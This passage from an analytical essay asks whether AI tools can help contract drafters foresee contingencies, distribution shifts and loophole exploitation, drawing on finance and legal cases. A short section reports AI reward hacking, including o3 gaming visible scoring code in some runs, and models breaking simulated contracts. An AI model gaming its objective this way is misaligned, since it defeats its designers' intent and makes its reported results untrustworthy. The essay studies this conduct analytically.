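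This objection defeats the claim that lawyers can foresee genuinely novel contingencies but software cannot. It does not defeat the sceptical argument, because that argument compares what people can foresee with and without the tool. If neither the lawyer nor the model can foresee a contingency, cheaper access to the model will not help anyone include it in the contract.

The lawyer has advantages that a larger record would not automatically give the model. She can visit the bottle plant, talk to the mould-maker and learn of his retirement, which no text mentions. Software can also gather new evidence if somebody lets it send questions or read the plant's sensors. In both cases, the advantage comes from the new information.

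People might also vary more than models do, in which case ten lawyers would produce a more varied list than ten models. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but gave up on the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a group of people might choose it nearly as often as the models did.

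### Forecasting questions that somebody else wrote

Forecasting contests seem to test foresight more directly, since nobody knows the answers when the models make their predictions. In *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026), ten AI assistants each made one forecast of the whole football tournament before it began, using the same information and the same form. After the 104 matches, GPT-5.5 Thinking led with 744 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 717 and Gemini with 699, and was the only one to pick Spain as champion. One tournament is a small sample, and Shianifar and Faiud warn that the ranking depends heavily on how the contest scores the knockout rounds.

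The form covered scores, group rankings, the knockout bracket and final placings. A model therefore had to choose a champion from a known set of teams, and the contest did not test whether models could predict an abandoned match or anything else outside the form.

Contests about politics and economics cover more varied events, but they too supply the questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one comparison that used 200 questions and another, by the forecasting platform Metaculus, that used about 300. Metaculus also combined the best AI systems and compared them with groups of about ten expert forecasters on roughly 100 questions. Its report on the first quarter of 2025, cited in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), is titled "Pro forecasters crush bots". That result is more than a year old and may not hold for newer models. Even a model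 that beat every expert would not have shown that it can produce the description the dairy's lawyer needs, because models in these contests only estimate the probability of events that somebody else has described.

Good forecasting could still help with premise (2). A model could generate a thousand contingencies, estimate the probability and cost of each, and show the lawyer the worst twenty. This should work for events that resemble the questions people have tested it on, but it is harder to know whether it works for rare events. If 300 events each have a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them happens. A forecasting contest on those 300 events could therefore hardly distinguish a model that gives the right probability from one that gives a tenth of it.

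The hazard studies compare a model's answers with what experts already think, and the contests score answers to questions that the organizers wrote. Neither measures how often a short list contains the event that later surprises the parties to a contract. Researchers could test this more directly by asking lawyers and models to list contingencies when a contract is signed, putting the lists away until it ends, and then comparing them with what went wrong.

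### Why proofs are a different case

AI systems have recently proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so a model can do more than repeat what it has read. These proofs are weaker evidence that a model can find novel contingencies, because a proposed contingency cannot be checked the way a proof can. Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it exists, and a computer can do so if the proof is in a formal language.

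Checking makes up for poor ranking. Suppose only one attempt in 100,000 at a difficult theorem succeeds. A system that makes a million attempts will produce about ten correct proofs, and a reliable checking program will discard the rest with little computation. Suppose instead that a model gives the lawyer a million contingencies, ten of which will matter during the next three years. No program can discard the other 999,990 for her, because nobody can check whether a future event will happen. She can only estimate each event's probability, and that estimate depends on the same kind of learned relations as the original ranking.

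The mathematician has usually also chosen the problem, just as the organizers of a forecasting contest choose the questions. A system can choose its own problems, but the checking program verifies only that its theorems are true. Most true theorems are uninteresting, so somebody still has to select the important ones.

Parts of contract drafting resemble mathematics in that the lawyer can check a model's suggestions. If a model warns that the bottle agreement permits thinner walls, she can read the clause before anyone signs, and she can check a claim about the effect of resin prices with a spreadsheet. For such problems, a model that produces many poor suggestions and a few good ones may be very useful. But she has no comparable way to check whether shops will refuse the bottles for a reason nobody has yet discovered.

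## Regime change and distribution shift

A drafter can think of every event that occurs and still write the wrong term, because events sometimes stop having their usual effects. If resin makers switched from oil to plant sugar, a dairy whose contract linked the bottle price to the oil price would still pay more each time oil prices rose, although the bottle manufacturer's costs had not changed.

Such a switch is a distribution shift, meaning that the process producing a tool's current cases differs from the one that produced its record. The Good–Turing estimate assumes no such difference. Some shifts are easy to correct for, but others leave the drafter with almost nothing to work from.

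### What data can correct

Statisticians describe a case by its features, x, and its outcome, y. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a popular way to classify distribution shifts by which part of the relation between x and y stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of features changes but the chance of each outcome, given the features, does not. Suppose 8,000 of the insurer's 10,000 old agreements were between large firms, and 5 per cent of these ended in a dispute. The other 2,000 involved a small firm, and 30 per cent of these ended in a dispute, so the overall rate was 10 per cent. If half of the insurer's new customers are small firms, it should expect a rate of 17.5 per cent. The insurer can correct its tool by counting each old small-firm agreement 2.5 times and each of the others 0.625 times, then retraining on the reweighted record. *Shift Happens*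 (2021) describes this as a common remedy.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, changes how common each outcome is but not what cases with that outcome look like. Suppose the manufacturer must pay for leaks caused by bad moulding and the dairy for leaks caused by rough handling, and software infers the cause from the position of the crack. The two causes are equally common in its past cases. The crack follows the seam in 80 per cent of moulding faults and 20 per cent of handling accidents, so a leak with a seam crack has an 80 per cent chance of being a moulding fault. Then the dairy hires a careless haulier, and moulding now causes only a tenth of leaks. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a seam crack came from moulding falls to 31 per cent. The software can calculate the new proportions without knowing the cause of any new leak, because the share of leaks with seam cracks falls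 from 50 to 26 per cent, and under label shift this happens only if a tenth of leaks come from moulding.

Statisticians call a regime change such as the switch to sugar a concept shift, meaning a change in the relation between features and outcomes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a lender whose old data become misleading after a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. Reweighting the old cases does not help, because they follow the old relation, and new cases whose outcomes are unknown do not show the new one.

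A case can also lie outside the range of the record, such as a ten-year agreement when the longest in the insurer's files ran for five. The insurer then has no old cases to reweight and can only assume that some relation continues beyond the observed range. That assumption may be reasonable when estimating the cost of resin, but reckless when estimating how long a business partner will stay patient.

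The corrections work only if someone knows which kind of shift has occurred. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) describes situations where nobody can know this in advance and the competing assumptions give clearly different estimates. If the dairy treated the fall in seam cracks as a covariate shift, it would conclude that moulding caused 36 per cent of the new leaks instead of 10. An engineer would have to examine some of the new bottles to find out which estimate is right.

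### A limit on the error with new cases

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a rule learned from old cases can perform on new ones. The error rate on new cases is at most the error rate on old cases, plus a measure of how far the two populations differ, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both. In symbols,

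ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ.

Here h is the learned rule and ε is its error rate. The term ½d is the largest difference, for any pair of rules the tool could have learned, between how often the two rules disagree on old cases and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is ε_old(h\*) + ε_new(h\*), where h\* is the rule that minimizes this sum. The proof has three steps.

1. On new cases, h is wrong at most as often as h\* is wrong plus as often as h and h\* disagree.
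2. The two rules disagree on new cases at most ½d more often than on old ones.
3. On old cases, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h\*) of the time.

The insurer can estimate d without knowing any new outcomes. It mixes old and new agreements and trains a program to tell them apart. If the program does little better than chance, d is small. But an estimate from samples needs an extra margin, which can be very large. For a family of rules with a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of ten, the formula gives a margin of about 57 percentage points with 10,000 cases from each population and 7 points with a million. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what the error depends on than for calculating it.

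A regime change can leave d at zero and appear only in λ. Suppose a tool uses the oil price to predict whether the manufacturer will lose money in a given month. The tool is wrong in 5 per cent of old months, and no other rule based on oil does better. After the switch to sugar, oil prices rise and fall exactly as before, so d is zero. But losses now occur in half of all months and have nothing to do with oil, so any rule based on oil is wrong half the time. So λ is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 60 per cent in new months. Because λ is the lowest combined error that any of these rules can achieve, a rule that is wrong in 5 per cent of old months must be wrong in at least 50 per cent of new ones.

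Estimating λ from data requires some new cases with known outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues were mainly interested in problems where λ is small, such as adapting a spam filter to a new user, since people generally agree on what is spam. Many later methods reduce d by transforming the features until old and new cases look alike. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that this does not guarantee a low error, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that this is because there may be no rule that does well on both populations.

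The dairy's lawyer is in a weaker position than the bound assumes. No new cases exist on the day of signing, so she has no data for estimating d either. Her tool's 5 per cent error on the record would be the same whether or not the switch to sugar was coming. To write the right clause, she has to know which relation will break, not just that the tool may become less accurate. The regime change is therefore itself a contingency she must foresee. A language model may well suggest the switch to sugar, because industries have changed their raw materials before, but it is less likely to suggest a break unlike any in its record.

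### Rules that change the behaviour behind them

People can cause a regime change by acting on what they have learned from the record. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticized using statistical relations from past data to predict the effects of new policies. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their decisions, which in turn changes the statistical relation. The classic example is the old association between high inflation and low unemployment, which some economists mistook for a lasting trade-off that governments could exploit. Lucas accepted that the models of his day were well designed for short-term forecasting, but argued that their success at it was no evidence they could predict the effects of a new policy.

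A contract term can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose manufacturers have usually bought resin six months ahead, so sudden price rises have seldom hurt them. The dairy concludes from this that it would lose little by accepting a clause that passes resin costs on to it. Once the clause is in force, the manufacturer has less reason to buy ahead, and the dairy pays for every sudden rise.

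Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

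Suppose a trade journal publishes the probability of a bottle shortage, and dairies stock up when the forecast is high. The true probability is 10 per cent if the journal publishes zero, and rises by six points for every ten points in the forecast. A forecast of 10 per cent therefore produces a 16 per cent risk, while a forecast of 25 per cent is accurate. If the journal keeps revising its forecast to match the latest risk, the forecast will approach 25 per cent. If each ten-point increase instead lowered the risk by 15 points, because manufacturers rushed to build capacity, successive forecasts would swing further and further apart. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem that repeated retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

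*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) extends the optimistic reply by showing how to find predictors that shape social outcomes and still predict them, without assuming that outcomes respond smoothly. An accurate forecast can still do harm, as the journal's forecast did by raising the risk of a shortage from 10 to 25 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a model helps to produce never contradict it.

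Contract drafting could develop a similar feedback loop if most firms used the same few tools. Suppose the tools all recommend linking the bottle price to one published resin index, which a trade journal compiles from freely negotiated prices. As more contracts use the index, the journal has fewer negotiated prices to compile, and the index becomes a poorer measure of cost. Later tools, trained on these contracts, treat the clause as even more standard. If the index fails, it fails in every contract that uses it, and the insurer receives all the claims at once. A clause that worked well when a few firms used it may therefore work differently when everyone does. This scenario is conjecture, and uniform drafting also has benefits, because courts and firms learn what a common clause means.

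### Three breaks and the warnings before them

On 20 April 2020, the futures price of US crude oil for May delivery fell from $18.27 to minus $37.63 a barrel. The pandemic had cut demand, storage at the delivery point in Oklahoma was nearly full or already booked, and traders who could not take the oil paid others to take it. The price of these futures had never been negative since trading began in 1983, and the standard formula for valuing options on them excluded negative prices. A rule that the bottle price changes by 4 per cent for every 10 per cent change in this oil price would have given a price of minus 2.2 cents for a ten-cent bottle.

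Negative prices were already familiar from the electricity and natural gas markets. On 8 April the exchange, CME, told its members that it was prepared to switch to a formula that allowed them, and a week later it let members test their systems. This gave brokers some time to prepare, although the software at one of them, Interactive Brokers, still could not handle negative prices. The notice did not help anyone who had signed a three-year agreement in 2018.

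LIBOR was a set of interest rates based on banks' reports of what they would pay to borrow from one another. The dollar rates alone were used in contracts worth about $200 trillion. In July 2017 the head of Britain's financial regulator announced that the agency would stop compelling banks to report after 2021. Most of the rates ended that year, and the main dollar rates ended in June 2023. Many older contracts had a term for a missing rate, which required someone to ask banks for quotations or reuse the last published figure. This suited a gap of a few days, but if the rate disappeared for good, the banks might refuse to quote, and reusing the last figure could turn a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. Lawmakers in New York and Washington eventually supplied a replacement rate for contracts without a workable term.

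After regulators found that banks had manipulated LIBOR, a 2012 review for the British government urged users to check whether their contracts provided for the rate becoming unavailable. The problem closely resembled the one in Oglebay Norton v Armco, where the index and its substitute also depended on the same industry. A tool trained on the record of 2012 could therefore have identified the problem, yet many parties kept signing contracts with the old terms.

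In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising too many false alarms. A study of 24 US hospitals using the same software found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent early in the pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Two kinds of shift probably caused the increase. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the average patient was sicker, and a new virus caused symptoms that had previously indicated other infections.

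The sepsis software's record contained no patient with Covid-19, but public health experts had warned of a pandemic for years, and an exercise in New York in October 2019 simulated one caused by a coronavirus. A hospital that took the warning seriously would still have had to work out how a pandemic would affect its software, without knowing the symptoms of a disease that did not yet exist.

Someone had described each kind of event beforehand. The LIBOR warning gave drafters enough time and detail to write a better clause. The oil warning came too late for long-term contracts, and the pandemic warnings left most of the consequences to be worked out.

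### Models after their training data end

Language models face a distribution shift as soon as developers release them, because people use them on events later than their training data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained small models, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from other years. Performance worsened steadily as the gap in time grew, and worsened more on text from later years than on text from earlier years. They also tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated material. Predicting a model's next yearly score from its latest score alone, rather than from the average of all its past scores, cut the typical error by about a third.

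More recent material is not always harder for models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse at predicting the citations in more recent scientific papers in one collection, but better on questions about more recent news in another. The news questions ended in 2020, long before these models appeared, so the news scores reflect differences between periods rather than ignorance of recent events.

Law provides a clearer test, because a statute can change overnight. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 115 questions about German provisions that lawmakers amended after the models' training ended. One is about a tenant who objected to an eviction by email in February 2025. The objection was valid, but before 1 January that year it would have needed a handwritten signature.

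| Fully correct outcomes | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No outside sources | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Search limited to the law in force on the date | 83% | 83–87% |

Without outside sources, neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 times, and ChatGPT-5.1 never did. Prior and colleagues chose questions where the old law gives the wrong answer, so these figures do not measure how often a lawyer would be misled in ordinary work. They do show that most of the errors can be corrected once someone has published the new law, but the dairy's lawyer needs to know about amendments that parliament has not yet passed.

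The evidence is mixed on how well language models predict events that have not happened yet. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them look anything up. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. On questions resolved after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the score of about 0.216 from giving every question the average frequency of "yes". Accuracy did not collapse on these newer questions, but the models' errors became more alike, with the average correlation rising from 0.42 to 0.62, so a second model is less useful as a check on newer events. However, June 2025 was an imperfect boundary, because the paper lists training data running past that date for three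 of the four Claude models.

Systems that can search the news do much better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison relied on human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical extrapolation. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These results supersede the earlier contests that human professionals won easily, and make it hard to argue that tools trained on the past cannot predict one-off events.

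A regime change could still remove part of this advantage. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a forecasting company, attributes much of the systems' success to their ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites AI research itself as a field where this approach has repeatedly failed. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. The article lists this estimate among their failures. Some experts reply that these errors are all a single correlated mistake and do not discredit the method.

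Contract clauses also call for conditional forecasts, which predict what would follow if something happened. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers expect gradual improvement. It is also unclear how well the systems forecast several years ahead, because most tests use questions that resolve sooner.

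### What a drafter can use before signing

The dairy can monitor the relation on which its price clause depends and respond when it breaks. A tool that is normally wrong in 5 per cent of months has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of being wrong at least twice in four months by bad luck. The lawyer can therefore write into the agreement that the parties must renegotiate after two large errors in four months. She doesn't need to know whether sugar or something else will cause the break. This is the most useful thing a drafter can get from detection, but she has to choose what to monitor, and the outcomes must arrive quickly. If the relevant outcome came once a year, the agreement would end before the fourth outcome.

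Retraining helps whoever uses the tool next. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. But retraining can account for a change only after it appears in the data, and Prior and colleagues find this limitation even in legal models designed for regular updates. Retraining also does not change a clause that the parties have already signed. They could agree to follow whatever the current version of the tool recommends, as in a self-driving contract, but they would be accepting terms that neither has seen.

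A better choice of features can keep a clause working through some changes without any update. Economists responded to Lucas by building models on people's preferences and on technology, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed. The dairy can do the same by linking its price to resin instead of oil. A bottle needs roughly the same weight of plastic whether the resin comes from oil or sugar, so the clause would still follow the manufacturer's costs after the switch. It is hard to know which relations will last. Data from several periods or countries can rule out those that have already failed somewhere, but a relation that has held everywhere so far may still fail.

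Stress scenarios avoid some of this difficulty because they do not require a probability. The lawyer can ask what each clause would do if the resin price fell below zero or rose tenfold, or if the index disappeared. A language model can run hundreds of these checks on a draft cheaply. Such checks would have exposed both the negative bottle price and the inadequate LIBOR terms, which a minimum price and a named replacement index might fix.

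Somebody still has to decide what to vary. Toby Shevlane of the forecasting company Mantic told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future as well as answer them. His company sells AI forecasts, and forecasting contests do not test the ability to write questions. If that ability proves reliable, the lawyer could use it to find regime changes she would not have thought to include.

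## Circumstances created to fall outside the rule

The oil price collapsed in 2020 regardless of how anyone had worded a price clause, but a counterparty can read a clause and arrange events so that it does not apply. Even a very small gap in a contract can therefore be expensive if somebody profits from creating the circumstance that the contract does not cover.

### Average losses and worst cases

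Suppose the bottle agreement has the right term in 99.9 per cent of cases, and the dairy loses $1 million in each of the others. If chance alone decides which cases arise, the dairy's average loss is 0.001 × $1,000,000, or $1,000. But suppose the manufacturer can bring about one of the circumstances the agreement misses, and would gain $300,000 by doing so. If finding one costs $50,000, the manufacturer has good reason to look, and the dairy's expected loss is close to $1 million.

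Better drafting reduces these losses unequally. If the dairy's lawyer closes nine-tenths of the gaps, the average loss from chance falls to $100. The dairy still loses $1 million to a determined manufacturer, unless the remaining gaps cost more to find than they are worth. The insurer's estimate that 6 per cent of disputes will have new causes is of little use here, because it depends on nobody choosing the next dispute.

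Most suppliers would not do this, because they want repeat business and might lose in court. But if one manufacturer in a hundred would exploit the gap, the dairy's average loss is $10,990, about eleven times the loss from chance alone. An old gap can also become dangerous when searching gets cheaper. A gap that would earn the manufacturer $30,000 is safe if it costs $50,000 to find, but not if software can find it for $1,000.

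In one reading Tirole gives of his model, a seller finds a way to satisfy the contract that is cheaper for her but worse for the buyer, who then has to renegotiate to make her follow the spirit of the agreement as well as the letter. Suppose thinner bottle walls save the manufacturer $10,000 a month but cost the dairy $30,000 a month in leaks. The dairy would pay up to $30,000 a month for the old walls, and the manufacturer would accept anything above $10,000. If they split the difference, the dairy pays an extra $20,000 a month for walls it thought the original contract covered.

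### Three exceptions in one loan agreement

*J. Crew, Nine West, and the Complexities of Financial Distress* (Ayotte and Scully, 2021) describes how the clothing retailer J. Crew moved most of its trademarks out of its lenders' reach. By 2016 the company needed to refinance some notes whose interest it had been adding to the debt. The trademarks could have backed new borrowing, but they were already collateral for an earlier loan.

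Section 7.02 of that 101-page loan agreement listed 21 kinds of investment that J. Crew could make. The agreement's terms applied to "restricted" subsidiaries but not to "unrestricted" ones, whose assets did not back the loan. J. Crew combined three of the permitted investments.

1. Two exceptions allowed it to invest $150 million and $100 million in restricted subsidiaries, or $250 million in total.
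2. A valuation firm put the trademarks at $347 million, so J. Crew transferred 72 per cent of them to a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.
3. Another exception, section 7.02(t), allowed a subsidiary of this type to make further investments with what it had received. J. Crew used it to pass the trademarks to a new unrestricted subsidiary.
4. J. Crew then issued new notes backed by the trademarks and exchanged them for the old ones.

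Ayotte and Scully think J. Crew probably negotiated section 7.02(t) so that it could invest in foreign businesses without paying extra US tax. The company later read the section as covering any asset in any amount. It asked a court to confirm this reading, and offered its lenders partial repayment if a majority agreed to drop the dispute. If a majority accepted, a lender who refused would have received no repayment and lost the right to sue.

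Buccola and Nini (2024) report in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* that lawsuits over such transfers had always been settled. No court had ruled on whether the basic manoeuvre was allowed, although Buccola and Nini consider the permissions behind it relatively clear.

### An exchange that the parties called a purchase

*In re Serta Simmons Bedding, LLC* (2026), a judgment of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, deals with a manoeuvre by a mattress maker and some of its lenders. Serta had borrowed $1.95 billion in 2016. The loan agreement required a lender who received more than its share of a repayment to share the benefit with the others. It made one exception for an "open market purchase" of loans, which it did not define.

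Serta needed money in 2020, and two groups of lenders competed to provide it. One proposed moving Serta's intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary, much as J. Crew had done. Serta chose the other group, which held slightly more than half of the main loan. This majority amended the agreement to allow new debt that ranked ahead of the existing loans. It lent Serta $200 million and exchanged about $990 million of its old loans for $734 million of the new debt. The parties called the exchange an open market purchase. The excluded lenders held about $895 million of the old loans, which would now be repaid only after the new debt.

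A New York judge refused to block Serta's deal in 2020, and a bankruptcy judge found it valid in 2023. On December 31, 2024, a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that an open market purchase means buying loans on the market where they trade, whereas Serta had dealt privately with chosen lenders. Octus quotes the court's warning that such exceptions "will often not justify an uptier", the industry's name for this kind of exchange.

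In July 2026 the bankruptcy court ordered the majority lenders to pay $261 million plus 9 per cent annual interest. Aycock (2026), in *$400M Serta Ruling Offers Warning On Uptier Deal Risks*, puts the total at roughly $400 million. The lenders could still appeal (Stretto, *Serta on Remand*, 2026).

The appeals court read the agreement as having covered the case all along. But the excluded lenders waited four and a half years for that ruling, and another court might have ruled differently. In 2024 a New York appeals court sided with the majority lenders in a dispute over another agreement with the same phrase, reasoning that the deal had affected the other lenders' loans only indirectly.

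### A payment missed on purpose

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a company's debts. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company fails to pay what it owes. Kramer Levin's *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies* (2018) explains that a missed payment of only $1 million was usually enough to trigger the standard contract. A default that small might not entitle the company's other creditors to demand their money back.

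GSO, the credit business of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought swaps on the US home builder Hovnanian. According to a lawsuit that IFR reported, GSO offered Hovnanian a loan well below market rates if it defaulted on an existing bond. A Hovnanian affiliate agreed to buy $26 million of the company's notes, and the refinancing terms barred Hovnanian from making its next interest payment to the affiliate. That payment was $1.04 million, according to Mondaq, just above the threshold. All other noteholders would be paid, so the default would hurt hardly anyone except the firms that had sold the swaps.

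One of those firms, Solus, went to court, but in January 2018 a judge declined to block the refinancing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The parties later settled on terms that released Hovnanian from its promise not to pay, so the default never happened.

Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020) describes how ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, responded. Under new terms that took effect in January 2020, a missed payment on a company's debt triggers a swap only if it results from, or causes, a decline in the company's creditworthiness.

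### Clauses that came after the manoeuvres

The drafters already knew the concepts needed to foresee these manoeuvres, such as subsidiaries, debt exchanges and missed payments. The surprises came from new combinations of them. Section 7.02 of the J. Crew agreement had 21 exceptions, which form 1,330 possible groups of three. A lawyer could review every group in about 22 hours at a minute each, but she would also have needed to think of checking whether the trademarks could leave the lenders' reach, and to follow the section's 32 cross-references.

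After J. Crew, similar weaknesses were much easier to find. The Business of Fashion reported that one research firm had listed 59 companies with such "trap doors" in their debt documents. A prediction tool could help with this kind of search, since past cases now include the manoeuvre.

Buccola and Nini examined how drafters responded by reading 664 loan contracts signed between January 2016 and June 2022.

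| Protection in new loans | Before the manoeuvre | By mid-2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans unrestricted subsidiaries | About half | About half |
| Keeps important intellectual property out of unrestricted subsidiaries, where the loan permits them | None | More than half |
| Blocks an exchange like Serta's by any means | About 40% | About 85% |
| Requires the consent of all or nearly all lenders before other debt can rank ahead | About 10% | About 70% |

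The specific defence against J. Crew's move took a couple of years to appear and became common only after several other companies had moved intellectual property in 2020. Drafters responded to Serta much faster. But about 40 per cent of loans had already blocked that exchange, mostly by accident, because they kept an older ban on borrowers buying back their own loans. About one loan in ten already had the clause that later became the usual defence, so drafters do sometimes guard against a manoeuvre before it happens.

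Drafters also had warnings. Buccola and Nini note that iHeart Media and Claire's Stores used unrestricted subsidiaries against bondholders in the year before J. Crew's transfer, and that in 2017 the clothing company NYDJ planned an exchange much like Serta's. GSO had made deals similar to the Hovnanian one with Codere and Norske Skog. A tool with a broad enough record could have identified these cases, but they attracted less attention than the larger disputes that followed.

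Some remaining gaps may be deliberate. Buccola and Nini infer from the first row of the table that unrestricted subsidiaries are useful enough to some borrowers to justify the risk. Other gaps remain because the new clauses are narrow. Orrick's *A "Trap Door" Intact* (2020) criticized most early J. Crew clauses for addressing that company's particular steps instead of the wider problem. CreditSights (2025) shows how two common exceptions can still combine to allow potentially unlimited transfers to unrestricted subsidiaries. Cahill (2025) found that new loans that year restricted a newer manoeuvre that gives lenders two claims on the same assets, but generally did not limit the selective buybacks that an exchange like Serta's requires.

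### Software that pursues a written objective

An AI system can exploit a gap in its objective without intending to cheat. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the strategies available to a program exploits such a gap, and that these strategies score higher than any that do the task as intended. If the program tries 100,000 strategies at random and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 99.995 per cent chance of keeping one that exploits the gap. The boat-racing system that circled its targets found such a strategy by trial and error.

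A language model can also read the scoring rule and work out how to exploit it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had raised its score illegitimately in about 30 per cent of runs on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent on a broader set. METR suggested that the rates differed largely because o3 could see the full scoring code in the first set. When asked afterwards, the model acknowledged that its behaviour was not what the user wanted.

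The comparison with a hostile counterparty has limits. The designers usually own the system and can change its objective as soon as they notice a problem, whereas the dairy needs the manufacturer's consent to change their agreement. But a supplier worries about lawsuits and lost customers, and an AI system may not respond to these unless its designers give it a reason to. In ContractSim, for example, the models broke fewer contracts when the researchers told them that the same parties would deal with each other again.

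### Searching for loopholes before signing

Drafters can use the same tools to find loopholes first. This is a strong reply to the sceptical argument because a loophole in the wording already exists at signing, and a lawyer can check it by reading the clauses.

Free Systems used a simple form of this approach in its experiment with prediction-market rules. Its grader was at first too lenient towards rules that let "a census of credible reporting" decide a bet, so the researchers told it to judge each rule by the weakest way of settling the bet that the wording allowed. An opponent would read a rule in a similar way. The experiment tested whether the scores predicted disputes, not whether anyone could profit from the flaws, so it is only indirect evidence that AI can find loopholes.

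The dairy also has to close every loophole that matters, because the manufacturer needs only one. Suppose a draft contains 20 loopholes, and each side's software has a 90 per cent chance of finding any given one. The dairy closes 18 on average. If the two programs make independent errors, the manufacturer has an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one that the dairy missed. Raising the dairy's success rate to 99 per cent would lower that chance to about 17 per cent.

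However, if both sides' software found exactly the same loopholes, the manufacturer would find none that the dairy had missed. The similarity between language models therefore helps a lawyer whose opponent relies on the same models, even though it gives her less varied warnings.

The dairy's search ends at signing, but the manufacturer can keep searching for three years. During that time it will probably get better models, and it will learn which circumstances have arisen. J. Crew exploited its 2014 agreement at the end of 2016, and in 2020 Serta's lenders used the exception in their 2016 agreement.

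A court can still rule after the opponent has acted, and the prospect of a judgment like the one against Serta's lenders may deter others. Aycock concludes from recent cases that courts apply loan agreements as written and will not override the text for the sake of fairness. Judges have some room to intervene because the law implies a duty of good faith into contracts. In 2020 a New York court allowed a claim under this duty to proceed against a $100 million refinancing that the plaintiff called a "subterfuge". But another court had held in 2008 that the duty cannot override express terms.

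Amendments can limit the damage by closing a loophole after its first use. ISDA let firms add its new terms to existing swaps by signing up to a single protocol, and more than 1,300 did so. They probably agreed more easily because many of them both buy and sell swaps and could not be sure which side of the next dispute they would be on. A borrower that may want to use a loophole has less reason to close it. The power to amend can also be dangerous, as when Serta's majority lenders used it to put themselves ahead of the other lenders.

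Cheaper searching helps the two sides unequally. The dairy has to check every agreement it signs, while an opponent can concentrate on the agreements where it has the most to gain. A law firm that drafts standard forms has an advantage because it can pay for one thorough search and use the result in thousands of contracts, though an opponent who finds a flaw in a standard form can exploit it just as widely.

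The two parties may also have opposite interests while drafting. J. Crew negotiated the exception that it later used against its lenders, and Tirole notes that a seller may have little incentive to reveal problems with a design. So the dairy cannot rely on the manufacturer to report what its software finds, and has to search the draft itself.

ISDA's new term reduces the need for such a search by making the payout depend on whether the company's creditworthiness has declined, instead of listing the ways someone might manufacture a default. It therefore also covers schemes that nobody has devised yet. But the parties have less certainty about the result, because a committee has to decide whether each missed payment meets the requirement, using guidance whose list of indicators is expressly incomplete.

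## How much incompleteness remains when thinking ahead is cheap

When searching for contingencies takes less effort, the dairy's contract will have fewer gaps, but how many remain depends on how many a search could find at all.

### A standard form that may not fit

Tirole's model compares the cost of thinking before signing with the cost of correcting the contract later. The dairy and the manufacturer start from a standard form. With probability ρ, the form does not fit their deal, and some other agreement, which neither firm can yet describe, would suit them better. If they discover this only after delivery, correcting the contract costs an extra amount, a. If the dairy thinks before signing and the form does not fit, it finds the right agreement with probability b. The cost of thinking, T(b), starts at zero, rises ever more steeply, and grows without limit as b approaches 1.

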